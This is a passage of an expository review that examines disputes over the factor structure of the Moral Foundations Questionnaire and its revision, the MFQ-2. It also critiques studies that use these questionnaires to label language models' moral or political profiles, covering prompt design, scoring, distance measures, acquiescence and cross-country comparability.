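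The loadings on the other factor were forced to be positive. That factor could reflect a general level of moral concern, or it could reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The questionnaire has no reverse-scored items, so its results can't distinguish between the two.

The researchers built the final model on half of their sample, where it had a CFI of .963. Its CFI in the other half was .956. They then fitted this model and each of the simpler ones leading up to it to four data sets that other researchers had collected. The table gives the CFI at each step.

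| Model | Quantities estimated | YourMorals | US, 2014 | US, 2018 | Chinese students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five foundations | 100 | .813 | .816 | .801 | .607 |
| + method factors | 130 | .877 | .875 | .871 | .794 |
| + individualizing and binding factors | 161 | .913 | .910 | .912 | .835 |
| + two new foundations | 172 | .931 | .929 | .932 | .871 |
| + tilt | 202 | .955 | .952 | .964 | .911 |
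| + general factor | 232 | .971 | .964 | .969 | .932 |

Going from five to seven foundations, the change the paper is known for, accounts for only about an eighth of the total improvement in each sample. The method factors bring the largest gain in every sample, and among the Chinese students they account for more than half of the total. The gains depend partly on the order of the steps, and the two new foundations add only 11 extra quantities, compared with about 30 for each of the other steps. Zakharin and Bates did not test seven foundations on their own, so a researcher who simply added up the items in seven groups instead of five could not claim the fit of the full model, which also contains six other factors.

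The model's size is a reason for caution. Each item loads on five factors, which are its foundation, its format, its individualizing or binding group, tilt and the general factor. Not counting the 30 intercepts, the model estimates 202 parameters to explain 465 variances and covariances, whereas the five-factor model estimates 70.

CFI only weakly penalizes a model for adding too many quantities. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), a related measure, penalizes them more heavily, and the final model does less well on it. Zakharin and Bates had set a TLI of .95 as their standard beforehand. The model reached it only in the YourMorals sample (.951) and fell short in both British halves (.939 and .927), both American samples (.941 and .948) and the Chinese sample (.887).

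The model scored better than every simpler model in every sample on the Akaike information criterion, which also penalizes added parameters. Its advantage over the model without the general factor was small in the 2018 American data.

### Three factors, one of them liberty

In *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, Harper and Rhodes (2021) instead reduced the number of factors. They added nine items about liberty, which moral foundations theorists had proposed as a sixth foundation, and gave the longer questionnaire to 428 British people recruited through social media.

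Harper and Rhodes first ran a parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more of the data than factors from random numbers would. It pointed to five factors, but they kept three because the fourth and fifth had only a few items each. "Traditionalism" combined loyalty, authority and purity, "compassion" combined care and fairness, and "liberty" consisted of liberty items. Traditionalism and compassion are close to the familiar binding and individualizing groups.

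The loadings suggest that the discarded factors were meaningful. The two items that defined the fourth factor, about showing a lack of loyalty and betraying one's group, both belong to Zakharin and Bates's "loyalty to clan" factor.

The fifth factor looks like an effect of question format. All six relevance items for care and fairness loaded above .40 on compassion, but none of the judgment items did. Three of those judgment items instead loaded above .40 on the fifth factor. Harper and Rhodes dropped that factor, which left them with a compassion scale made entirely of relevance items.

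They then tested the three factors on 322 other British respondents. The fit was poor, with a CFI of .77 and an RMSEA of .08. They checked where the model fit badly and removed the worst items, which left 18 and raised CFI to .87. They compared this with a CFI of .73 for the original five factors, but the comparison favors their model because they chose the 18 items using the same respondents. Dropping items also changes the baseline that CFI uses. They did not test the shortened version on a third sample.

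Some results also changed between the two samples. The correlation between traditionalism and compassion rose from −.05 to .30, and the alpha for liberty fell from .72 to .54. These changes may not be due to chance alone, because the first sample was 70% male and the second 61% female, and the scales had lost some items in between.

The three factors did slightly better than the six foundations at predicting how people in the first sample intended to vote in the 2016 Brexit referendum. Together with political orientation, two kinds of social insecurity and background variables, they gave a pseudo-R² of .512, compared with .468 for an earlier analysis of the same data with six foundations. (Pseudo-R² is roughly the share of variance explained, adapted for yes-or-no outcomes.) But only liberty made a clear independent contribution, so regrouping the original five foundations explains little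 of the improvement.

### Better fit is not proof

Zakharin and Bates acknowledge that bifactor models can fit quirks of a particular sample, so they tested theirs on new data. Their model has the most convincing replication of the three rivals because they fixed which items load on which factors before looking at the later samples. Wormley and colleagues found their improvement in five samples, and the gains from method factors in all of Zakharin and Bates's samples support that finding. The three-factor model has not passed a comparable test.

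Zakharin and Bates found good fit in both Britain and the United States, but this does not show that the two countries' scores are comparable. They estimated the loadings separately in each sample, and the estimates differed. They attribute the differences to chance, but they didn't test whether the loadings were equal across samples.

More data cannot rule out every wrong structure, because two models with different meanings can imply exactly the same correlations. In the earlier example, the four purity items formed two pairs, one for a disgust factor and one for a religion factor, and the two factors were correlated. This made items in the same pair correlate at .64 and items from different pairs at .16.

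Suppose instead that all four items load .4 on a general factor, that the items in each pair also load .693 on a factor of their own, and that the three factors are uncorrelated. Items from different pairs then correlate at .4 × .4 = .16, and items in the same pair at .16 + .693² = .64. These correlations are identical to those in the first model, so no sample, however large, could show which model is right.

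The interpretations are very different, though. In the first model, people have two distinct concerns that tend to go together. In the second, they have two unrelated concerns and a general tendency to give higher answers, which might reflect moral seriousness or just a habit of agreeing. Deciding between the models takes other evidence, such as reverse-scored items, an independent measure of acquiescence, or an outcome that only one of the factors should predict. Zakharin and Bates recommend all three as future work. They expect scores from their model to predict political and religious attitudes better than the five totals do, but they have not tested this.

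Method factors have support beyond model fit, because researchers knew beforehand that the questionnaire contains two kinds of question. The split of loyalty and purity is more tentative, because Zakharin and Bates found the new groups in the data and named them afterwards, though the groups reappeared in other samples.

### Why fairness became two foundations

The developers of moral foundations theory wrote a new questionnaire instead of repairing the old one statistically. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced this questionnaire, the MFQ-2. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the populations psychologists study most.

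The MFQ-2 has six foundations because it replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. Equality concerns equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality concerns rewards that match merit or contribution. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and other researchers had found that people's beliefs about just distribution separate into these two kinds. Atari and colleagues stress that the two are not opposite ends of one scale, so someone can want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality.

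The data support treating equality and proportionality as separate foundations. Across 19 countries, the correlation between them averaged .21 and ranged from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. With the other foundations held constant, people further to the political right scored lower on equality and higher on proportionality.

The old fairness score seems to have mostly missed proportionality rather than mixed it with equality. When Atari and colleagues tested candidate items on 494 Americans, the six that became the equality scale correlated with the old fairness score at .12 to .37, while the six that became the proportionality scale correlated at only −.08 to .18. For the Americans, at least, the revision added a concern that the MFQ had barely measured.

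The new equality scale is also narrower than the old fairness scale. All six items are about money, resources or the sharing of rewards, and none mentions rights, justice or discrimination, although the definition of equality includes equal treatment.

### How the 36 items were chosen

Atari and colleagues wrote 116 statements and cut them down in four rounds. They tested the first version on 840 people in the United States and India, which left 90 items. Another 971 people in the United States, India and Iran took part in the next round, which left 71. (Only 100 of them were Iranian, partly because economic sanctions made it impossible to pay people there.)

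The third round surveyed 1,549 people in the United States, Ecuador and China, countries chosen because they are culturally far apart. It left 50 items, one of them new. In each round, the researchers combined statistical criteria, such as loadings and extreme averages, with their own judgment about which items were redundant or too narrow.

For the last round, Atari and colleagues recruited 3,902 people through online panels in 19 other countries, about 205 in each. The countries were in Latin America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, plus Japan and New Zealand. They set targets for age, gender and political orientation, so these samples are far more varied than the YourMorals visitors. After analyzing the answers, they dropped 14 items that loaded on more than one factor.

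They also dropped the relevance format, which they considered confusing and harmful to reliability. Respondents now rate every statement from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), so answers can no longer differ because two halves of the questionnaire use different formats. But because all 36 items share the new format, any effect it has on answers can't be separated from a general factor by comparing formats.

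The MFQ-2 also has no reverse-scored items. The first pool contained several, but results in the supplement show that they worked badly in India. Agreement that rebelling against authorities is sometimes justified should correlate negatively with the old authority score. The correlation was −.50 among Americans but .03 among Indians. For the statement that nothing about the human body is sacred, the correlation with the old purity score was −.29 among Americans and .06 among Indians.

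Acquiescence could explain the difference, since people who agree with most statements will agree with both sides of a question. Misunderstood wording, careless answers or a real cultural difference could also explain it. All of these reversed items were dropped in the first round. Dropping them probably improved the fit, but it also removed the most direct way to detect acquiescence.

### How well the MFQ-2 fits

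Atari and colleagues report two main tests of the final 36 items. In exploratory structural equation modeling, which lets every item load on every factor, the six-factor model had a CFI of .979 and an RMSEA of .024. In a confirmatory analysis across the 19 countries, the CFI was .896 and the RMSEA was .052.

The confirmatory result is more relevant to the MFQ-2's scores, because the scoring, like the confirmatory model, assigns each item to only one foundation. Its CFI is higher than any of the eleven given earlier for the original 30 items, the highest of which was .876, but it still falls just short of the lenient standard of .90. Atari and colleagues also used the same respondents to choose the final 36 items, so the CFI may somewhat overstate how well the model fits.

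They also fitted the confirmatory model to each country separately, allowing the errors of 21 pairs of items to correlate. A correlated error lets two items have something in common besides their foundation. Several of the pairs are nearly the same question, such as the items on chastity and on virginity until marriage, or those on everyone having the same income and everyone making the same amount of money. Even with these allowances, the average CFI was only .89 and the average TLI .87, though the average RMSEA was acceptable at .056.

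The next table shows where the six scales are strong and weak. The loadings come from the exploratory model. Omega measures reliability and, unlike alpha, allows for unequal loadings. An intercept is out of line if it differs noticeably from its value in most countries.

| Foundation | Loadings of its six items | Average omega | Intercepts out of line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | .64 to .74 | .90 | 5.3% |
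| Equality | .38 to .88 | .89 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | .27 to .72 | .83 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | .10 to .83 | .89 | 24.6% |
| Authority | .32 to .59 | .86 | 16.7% |
| Purity | .21 to .84 | .82 | 39.5% |

Thirty-two of the 36 items load most strongly on the foundation they are supposed to measure, and the other four load most strongly on authority. One of those four, about a sports team's strength coming from its members' loyalty, loads .36 on authority and only .10 on loyalty. In Iurino and Saucier's analysis of the old short form, only 10 of 20 items loaded most strongly on their intended foundation.

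Care is the most convincing scale and purity the least. Two purity items, on chastity and virginity, load about .8, and one about unusual but harmless sexual fetishes loads .48. The other three, about treating the body as a temple, preferring natural medicines and disliking foul language, load below .30, so the purity factor is mostly about sexual restraint. None of the six items concerns disgusting or unnatural acts, which made up most of what Zakharin and Bates call purity in the old questionnaire. An MFQ purity score and an MFQ-2 purity score may therefore measure rather different things.

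The old grouping into individualizing and binding foundations also had little support. Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the six scores in each country and found only one cluster in 16 of the 19. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed their own cluster, as the theory predicts. In Peru, equality clustered with purity.

### Can countries be compared?

Expecting loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across 19 countries is unrealistic. Atari and colleagues used alignment, a method that looks for a solution in which most of these values are nearly equal and only a few differ a lot. They accepted a foundation as comparable if no more than 25% of its values differed that much.

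The loadings passed easily, and so did most of the intercepts. Loyalty barely passed. Of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries), 28 were out of line, and one more would have put it over the limit. Purity clearly failed, so the authors advise caution in comparing its averages. This matters because purity was also the foundation most closely related to culture. With latitude and longitude held constant, individual participants' purity scores correlated at .43 with their country's cultural distance from the United States, compared with .15 to .25 for the other five foundations.

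Passing this test also doesn't rule out differences in how people use the scale. Suppose everyone in one country answers half a point lower on every item out of habit. All six intercepts of a foundation then shift together, and the model treats this as lower average concern. Invariance tests detect items that behave differently from the others, so they can't detect a habit that affects all items equally.

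The national averages suggest this may be happening. Japan has the lowest average of the 19 countries on every foundation except purity. Egypt has the highest on every foundation except authority, where it comes a close second to Nigeria. Egyptians may really care more than Japanese people about merit, equality, loyalty and chastity, but a difference in how readily people choose high numbers would produce much the same pattern.

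This problem has less effect on comparisons of foundations within a country, because a habit that raises every answer equally does not change the differences between foundations.

### Other tests of the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues also tested whether the MFQ-2 or the original questionnaire better predicted 18 outcomes that the foundations should be related to, and they registered their predictions in advance. The 1,410 participants, most of them American, filled in both questionnaires and some of the outcome scales. The researchers report that the MFQ-2 explained more of the variation in the outcomes overall. This supports the MFQ-2 more strongly than model fit alone would, but people filled in the outcome scales themselves, so the way they tend to answer any questionnaire could account for part of the relationship.

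Later tests of translations have mostly been favorable. A confirmatory analysis of data from 947 Italian adults supported the six factors. In *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2*, Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández (2026) found adequate reliability in all four of their studies. In two of them, with 287 and 278 participants, they related the scores to negative attitudes toward people with obesity and toward migrants, and judged the Spanish version reliable and valid. But reliability is weak evidence about the number of factors, and agreement with other questionnaires is a weaker test of validity than agreement with behavior.

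*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) also addresses moral behavior and compares the revised theory with morality as cooperation, a rival theory that derives seven kinds of moral concern from seven kinds of cooperation. Such comparisons matter because a questionnaire can have a clean factor structure and still leave out part of morality. Factor analysis can only sort the items a questionnaire includes, so the original MFQ could not have revealed a proportionality factor with hardly any items to measure it.

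## How are answers turned into a moral or political profile of a model?

Researchers profile a language model much as they profile a person. They present the items, collect a number for each and apply the scoring key. But a person normally fills in the form once, whereas researchers can give a model the same item as often as they like and in any wording. They therefore have to make choices that rarely arise in surveys of people, and these choices can change the profile.

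An early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), gave the original 30 items to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3) and to Google's PaLM. Other researchers had tried the questionnaire in 2022 on Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgments, but GPT-3 and PaLM were general-purpose models. Both are long out of date, so their profiles are now only of historical interest, but later studies still follow the same basic procedure.

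### From an item to a score

Each prompt, the text that the model receives, contained instructions, the six permitted answers in words, an example and a single item. The example, "The sky is blue" followed by one of the six answers, such as "very relevant", showed the model what a reply should look like. Because a model may copy the example's answer, the researchers varied it. They started afresh for every item to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. People, by contrast, see all the items on one form, where they can notice a contradiction and correct it.

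The model then has to give one of the permitted answers. Abdulhai and colleagues left out another version of GPT-3, Ada, because its replies were unrelated to the questions. Chat models may also refuse or add unrequested explanations. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) had to rewrite their prompt several times before Anthropic's Claude complied. The final prompt required only a number, with no explanation.

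They judged draft prompts by whether the models kept to the format and whether the answers were ideologically coherent. The second criterion is a problem in a study of ideology because it favors prompts that make a model appear to have one. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, told models never to use words such as "cannot" or "however" and to write no negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. On a questionnaire without reverse-scored items, these instructions could raise every score by pushing models toward positive answers.

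A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers usually ask more than once. Abdulhai and colleagues report 50 repetitions per item in their main text, but their appendix describes only six, one for each possible answer in the prompt's example, at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's replies, and at 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. At that setting, only the example can make a difference, and since it has six versions, even 50 repetitions would contain at most six different prompts. The spread in the answers then mainly measures how far an irrelevant example sways the model, so it isn't comparable to the spread across 50 people.

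Researchers have to reduce a model's repeated answers to a single number. Abdulhai and colleagues kept the most common answer, because an average such as 3.4 is not an answer a person could give. This choice affects the result when a model's answers vary. If it answers 5 in 26 runs and 0 in the other 24, the most common answer is 5 but the average is 2.6.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, averages ten replies for most models. For some, the provider also reveals how probable each answer was, and Kirgis then weights the ratings by their probabilities. (The published formula uses only the three most probable ratings and doesn't rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. It therefore slightly understates the score whenever other answers have some probability.)

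Finally, the scoring key designed for people turns the 30 numbers into five foundation scores. This assumes that the six answers for each foundation measure the same thing in a model as well, which Abdulhai and colleagues did not test.

### From scores to a label

A set of five scores has no political meaning until someone compares it with people's scores. Abdulhai and colleagues used liberals, moderates and conservatives from three samples: the 1,613 website volunteers of 2009, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean students. For each of these nine groups they computed a distance,

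D = |m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + |m₃ − h₃| + |m₄ − h₄| + |m₅ − h₅|

where each m is one of the model's foundation scores and each h is the group's average on the same foundation. The closest group supplies the label.

| Model | Closest group | Distance | Second closest | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babbage | American conservatives | 2.600 | Volunteer conservatives | 3.230 |
| Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.500 | American moderates | 3.750 |
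| DaVinci2 | Volunteer conservatives | 1.230 | Volunteer moderates | 1.483 |
| DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.817 | Korean liberals | 1.833 |
| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.900 | Korean moderates | 0.933 |

Four of the five models came out closest to a conservative group, and the researchers suggested that the training data might have a slight conservative bias. But the margins are very small. Changing one answer by one point moves a foundation score by one sixth, or .167. If the score lies between the averages of two groups, the model moves closer to one and further from the other, so the difference between the two distances can change by up to .33. The margin between the two closest groups is smaller than that for every model except Babbage, so one different answer could change the label.

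The volunteers in the 2009 comparison group rated only 15 relevance considerations, but the models' scores also include 15 judgment items. DaVinci2's conservative label therefore comes from comparing answers to two different sets of questions. Three of the other language models had scores closest to those of a Korean group, which came from a sample that the five-factor model fits poorly.

The distance also favors conservatives when a model gives every question the same answer. In a made-up example, liberals average 3.5 on care and fairness and 2 on the three binding foundations, and conservatives average 3 on all five. A program that always prints 3 would be at a distance of 4 from the liberals and 0 from the conservatives. DaVinci2 was less extreme, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that it weighted the five foundations fairly evenly, and they give this as the reason it resembled conservatives.

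Telling DaVinci2 "You are politically liberal" reduced its distance from the liberal volunteers from 4.033 to 2.533. But telling it that it was conservative nearly doubled its distance from the conservative volunteers, from 1.230 with no political prompt to 2.437. The conservative prompt lowered its fairness score, although real conservatives also rate fairness highly.

### Conservative, liberal or neither?

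Two later studies of newer models reached different conclusions from this one and from each other.

| | GPT-3 and PaLM (2023) | Four chat models (2025) | 21 models (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 30 relevance and judgment items | Judgment items from 2009 | 116 short scenes |
| Human comparison | Liberals, moderates and conservatives in three samples | Liberals and conservatives among the volunteers of 2009 | Average of a national US sample |
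| Basis for the label | Closest group | Differences from each group | Direction of the difference from the average |
| Label | Mostly conservative | Neither | Liberal-leaning |

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested four chat models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Vicuna, an open model with few safety restrictions. They used moral statements from the second study of 2009 so they could compare the models with people who had answered the same kind of item. The statements are a weak measure even for people, since the four about loyalty had an alpha of only .24.

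When given no political instructions, the models agreed more strongly with each foundation's statements than either liberals or conservatives did. The table shows how many points higher the models' pooled average was than each group's.

| Foundation | Above liberals | Above conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
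| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| Sum | 4.41 | 3.49 |

All ten differences are statistically significant, and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models match neither group. But the bottom row gives the distance that Abdulhai and colleagues used, and by their rule the models would count as conservative. The case for that label is stronger after subtracting the models' average excess over each group, which leaves only the shape of the profile. The distance is then 2.59 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives. The models' profile has nearly the same shape as the conservatives' but is about 0.7 points higher.

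The overall level of the scores in the profile is uncertain, however. The paper describes a scale from 1 to 6, but its final prompt uses 0 to 5. If nobody converted one scale to the other, every difference in the table is off by a full point, though the shape of the profile would stay the same.

A general tendency to agree could produce much of this result. It would raise scores on all foundations, and the binding scores most, because the liberal average on those foundations leaves more room for an increase. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the models may simply tend to answer affirmatively, and say that it would take further experiments to separate this from an effect of their prompt.

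The models' imitations of liberals and conservatives fit this explanation. When prompted to take a liberal perspective, the models scored about 1.6 points lower on both purity and authority and came fairly close to real liberals. Prompting for a conservative perspective significantly changed only the fairness score.

The researchers also wrote 28 short biographies based on survey data about American liberals and conservatives, and asked the models to answer as these people. With the conservative biographies, the models scored 1.38 points higher than real conservatives on both authority and purity, which looks like stereotyping. The study mostly pools the four models, so its main results don't show whether all of them did this.

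Kirgis also labeled models liberal, but used different questions. Twenty-one models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI rated how wrong the acts in 116 scenes were, on a scale from 0 to 4. The scenes are the Moral Foundations Vignettes of Clifford and colleagues (2015), which cover the original five foundations, liberty, and violations of mere social norms. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

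On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

The models differ from the average American in the same direction as liberals usually do. Kirgis compared them only with that average, so this does not show that they resemble liberals. A tendency to give high ratings can't explain the pattern, since the models rated some kinds of violation lower than people did. Kirgis suggests another explanation for the loyalty result: loyalty in these scenes often conflicts with honesty, and companies train their models to be honest.

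Newer models may account for some of the disagreement between the labels. Of the five early models, only DaVinci3 did not come out closest to conservatives, and OpenAI is believed to have trained it with human feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that such training may have corrected a conservative tendency. But both 2025 studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, so models can't be the only difference between them. The questions seem at least as important, since a respondent can easily agree with a general statement in favor of authority and still find it only mildly wrong for a girl to break her curfew.

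### Profiles in other languages

Aksoy tested whether models apply English-language moral norms in every language. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral NeMo answered the MFQ-2 in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, 100 times in each language. The items came from the questionnaire's official translations. Aksoy translated the instructions by machine and had native speakers check them.

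The models' scores varied considerably by language. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 4.23 on proportionality in the languages Aksoy classes as Western (English, French, Russian and Spanish) and 3.30 in the other four. All four models scored higher on care in the Western languages. Aksoy concludes from this variation that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because scores can also differ between languages when a model understands one language less well or when a translated item is easier to agree with. The significance tests don't help much, since they treat 100 runs of one model like 100 separate people. With so many runs, even GPT-3.5-Turbo's difference of 0.08 points on equality was statistically significant.

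A comparison with people who speak each language is more informative. Aksoy drew 100 human respondents per language from the data of Atari and colleagues, for the six languages with enough answers. When the languages were pooled, GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty and authority, GPT-3.5-Turbo on proportionality and loyalty, and Llama on care. Mistral NeMo differed on all six foundations. But pooling can hide errors that cancel out, and the results for individual languages were worse for Arabic and Japanese than for English. The grouping of languages is also questionable, because the Spanish-speaking countries in the human data are all in Latin America.

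### Answering on behalf of other people

Other studies assign the model a persona, meaning a description of the person whose answers it should give. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six open models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from each of the 19 countries that Atari and colleagues studied. The models were a small and a large version each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and each model answered the questionnaire 50 times per country.

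Münker concludes that the models flatten cultural differences and represent Western countries better than others. The first claim holds for some of the models. With the small Mistral model, the country made a significant difference on only two of the 36 items. But it did so on 34 items with the small Qwen model, on 33 with the large Qwen model and on 32 with the large Mistral model. (A significant difference can still be in the wrong direction.)

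The claim about Western countries does not fit Münker's own table of distances between models and people. Averaged over the six models, South Africa has the smallest distance (1.235), and the five African countries average 1.42, compared with 1.57 for the five European ones. Münker labels the entries as mean absolute differences, but seven of them exceed 4, the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5. They may instead be sums, which could still be used to rank the countries.

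Much of the ranking probably reflects how high each model's answers are overall. Among the human samples, Japan generally had the lowest averages and Egypt the highest. Five of the six models were further from Japan than from any other country. The sixth, the small Mistral model, was closest to Japan (1.711) and furthest from Egypt (4.790), as one would expect if it gave low numbers to everything. A model can therefore appear to represent a country well just because its answers are about as high overall as those of people there.

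*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) found that open models given political personas answered inconsistently across repetitions. Their answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they were meant to represent, and conservative personas did especially badly. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues later found the same weakness in different models.

The largest comparison with human data is *Moral stereotyping in large language models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Graham and Atari helped to develop the questionnaires. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex.

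The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer 36 items, asking each item ten times per country. This produced 103,680 answers, which implies that they used six versions of the models. They ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro.

The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern persisted when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages. It also appeared with a questionnaire based on the rival theory of morality as cooperation, using data from 63 countries.

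These results contradict Münker's distances for Africa. The two studies used different models and instructions, but Zewail and colleagues had far more respondents and repeated the test with new data, so their ranking of regions deserves more trust. It is less clear what the models got wrong. If people in Nigeria and Morocco tend to choose higher numbers on any rating scale, a model that does not allow for this will appear to underestimate their morality, whichever questionnaire the researchers use.

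Asking a model to estimate other people's answers does not produce a profile of the model, because it could predict Egyptians' average answers perfectly and still give quite different answers when asked for its own.

### From moral values to political positions

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, assign moral values to a model and then measure its politics, which reverses the usual direction. They tested 12 models, including older open ones such as Llama 2 and the commercial GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is the newest model in any of these studies.

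In the basic version, the prompt gives the model a set of answers, presented as its own, that either endorse or reject the MFQ items for one foundation. The model then responds to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, an online test that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The table gives the average difference in score between endorsing and rejecting a foundation. Positive numbers indicate shifts to the economic right or toward authoritarianism.

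| Foundation | Economic shift | Social shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 |

Care and fairness moved the models to the left, and the binding foundations moved them toward authoritarianism, as moral foundations theory predicts. The models shifted most consistently for authority, where the average direction of the social shift was .92 on a scale from −1 to 1. For care it was −.50, as would happen if, for example, nine of the 12 models moved toward the libertarian end and three moved the other way.

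The wording of the task also affected the results. The social shift for authority grew from 6.80 to 9.28 when the model had to play a political strategist choosing positions to attract a voter with these values.

The shifts are large partly because the experiment compares two extremes, and a person who rejects every item about care would be very unusual. Another reason is that the two questionnaires cover overlapping subjects. A model that has just endorsed chastity and obedience to a commanding officer would contradict itself if it then answered questions about personal values and social order like a libertarian. The experiment therefore shows that the models have learned which moral and political opinions go together, but little about the values they express by default.

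Yuan and colleagues also tested utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, and for these they compared the models with 100 people. People who endorsed utilitarian choices were 0.77 points further to the economic right than those who rejected them. The models shifted by 2.35 points, about three times as much. The study has no human comparison for the five foundations, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate those links too.

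### How the studies describe the questionnaire

Several of these papers describe the theory or the questionnaire inaccurately. Haidt and Joseph proposed the moral foundations first, and researchers later tested them using factor analysis, with disputed results. Yet Abdulhai and colleagues and Kirgis both call moral foundations theory a factor analysis, and Abdulhai and colleagues also describe it as "extensively validated". Their abstract lists liberty as one of the five factors, although the questionnaire they used has no liberty items.

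Münker makes a similar mistake about the MFQ-2, listing its foundations as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The MFQ-2, developed by Atari and colleagues, has no liberty scale and divides fairness into equality and proportionality. Münker's appendix reproduces the correct 36 items, and the table of results uses the correct names, so the mistake probably did not affect the scores. It would still mislead readers who knew the questionnaire only from that description.

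Abdulhai, Smith-Vaniz, Kirgis, Münker and their co-authors do not mention the dispute over the factor structure. Aksoy does, citing Iurino and Saucier, Harper and Rhodes, and Akhtar and colleagues, and chose the MFQ-2 for this reason. But Aksoy says that the MFQ-2 gives consistent results across populations, without mentioning that purity failed the test of comparability between countries. Aksoy's comparisons of purity scores across languages therefore have the same problem that the MFQ-2 was supposed to avoid.

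## Which claims about a model depend on the factor structure?

Claims about how a model answers a single question don't depend on the factor structure. If a model calls cruelty extremely relevant in 50 runs out of 50, that is a fact about how it responds to that prompt, whether people's answers form two factors or seven. The structure matters when a researcher adds up several answers and names the total after a moral concern.

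### From an answer to an action

The table lists five claims someone might make about a model that has answered the six purity items, starting with the one that requires the fewest assumptions.

| Claim | Needs a factor model? | Needs invariance between people and models? | Needs evidence about behavior? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It gave these answers | No | No | No |
| Its average on these six items is high | No | No | No |
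| It places weight on purity | Yes | Only to compare the weight with people's | Not strictly |
| Its morality resembles a conservative's | Yes | Yes | Not strictly |
| It will act on these values, so it is aligned with some group | No | No | Yes |

To claim that a model gave certain answers, a researcher only needs an accurate record of the prompt, the settings and the model version. A claim about the model's average score also requires some arithmetic and a point of comparison. An average of 4 on the purity items is above the middle of the scale (2.5) and above the average for American political moderates (2.1), but neither comparison establishes that the model cares more about purity than the moderates do.

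The claim that a model "places weight on purity" requires its answers to the six purity questions to have a common source, and that source to be a concern for purity rather than, for example, a readiness to agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes a similar distinction for tests of ability. People who use a model want to know whether it can do mathematics, and its score on a set of mathematics problems is only evidence of that.

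The five-factor structure also has to hold in language models' answers. How well it fits people's answers doesn't establish this either way, because language models' answers could in principle fit it better or worse. A researcher can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. For example, the claim that a model rates disgusting acts as morally relevant depends on one item and can be checked without factor analysis.

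Saying that a model's morality resembles a conservative's means comparing it with people, so the items also have to work the same way in both. By the equation for a single item, the expected total on six items is

expected total = sum of the six ν + (sum of the six λ) × F

Suppose F, concern for purity, is measured in standard deviations among people, and each of the six items has a loading of .6 points on the answer scale, so the loadings add up to 3.6. If models answer every item half a point higher than equally concerned people would, their totals are 3 points too high. A researcher who assumes that the human intercepts apply would interpret this as about .83 standard deviations (3 / 3.6) of extra concern for purity.

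Shifts like this are plausible. One loyalty item is about pride in the history of one's country. A model has no country, so it has to answer as if it were a person who has one, and its answer may depend on which people its training leads it to imitate.

One model can't provide a test of invariance either, because 50 runs of it are no substitute for 50 different models.

To support a claim about how a model will act, researchers need to observe how it acts. They don't strictly need a factor model, since a single answer could turn out to predict behavior well. A clean factor structure also doesn't guarantee that a set of items predicts anything except answers to other questionnaires. Calling a model "aligned" with a group can mean that it holds the group's values or that it does what the group's members want. A model could give every purity item a 0 and still follow a religious user's dietary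 rules when planning meals.

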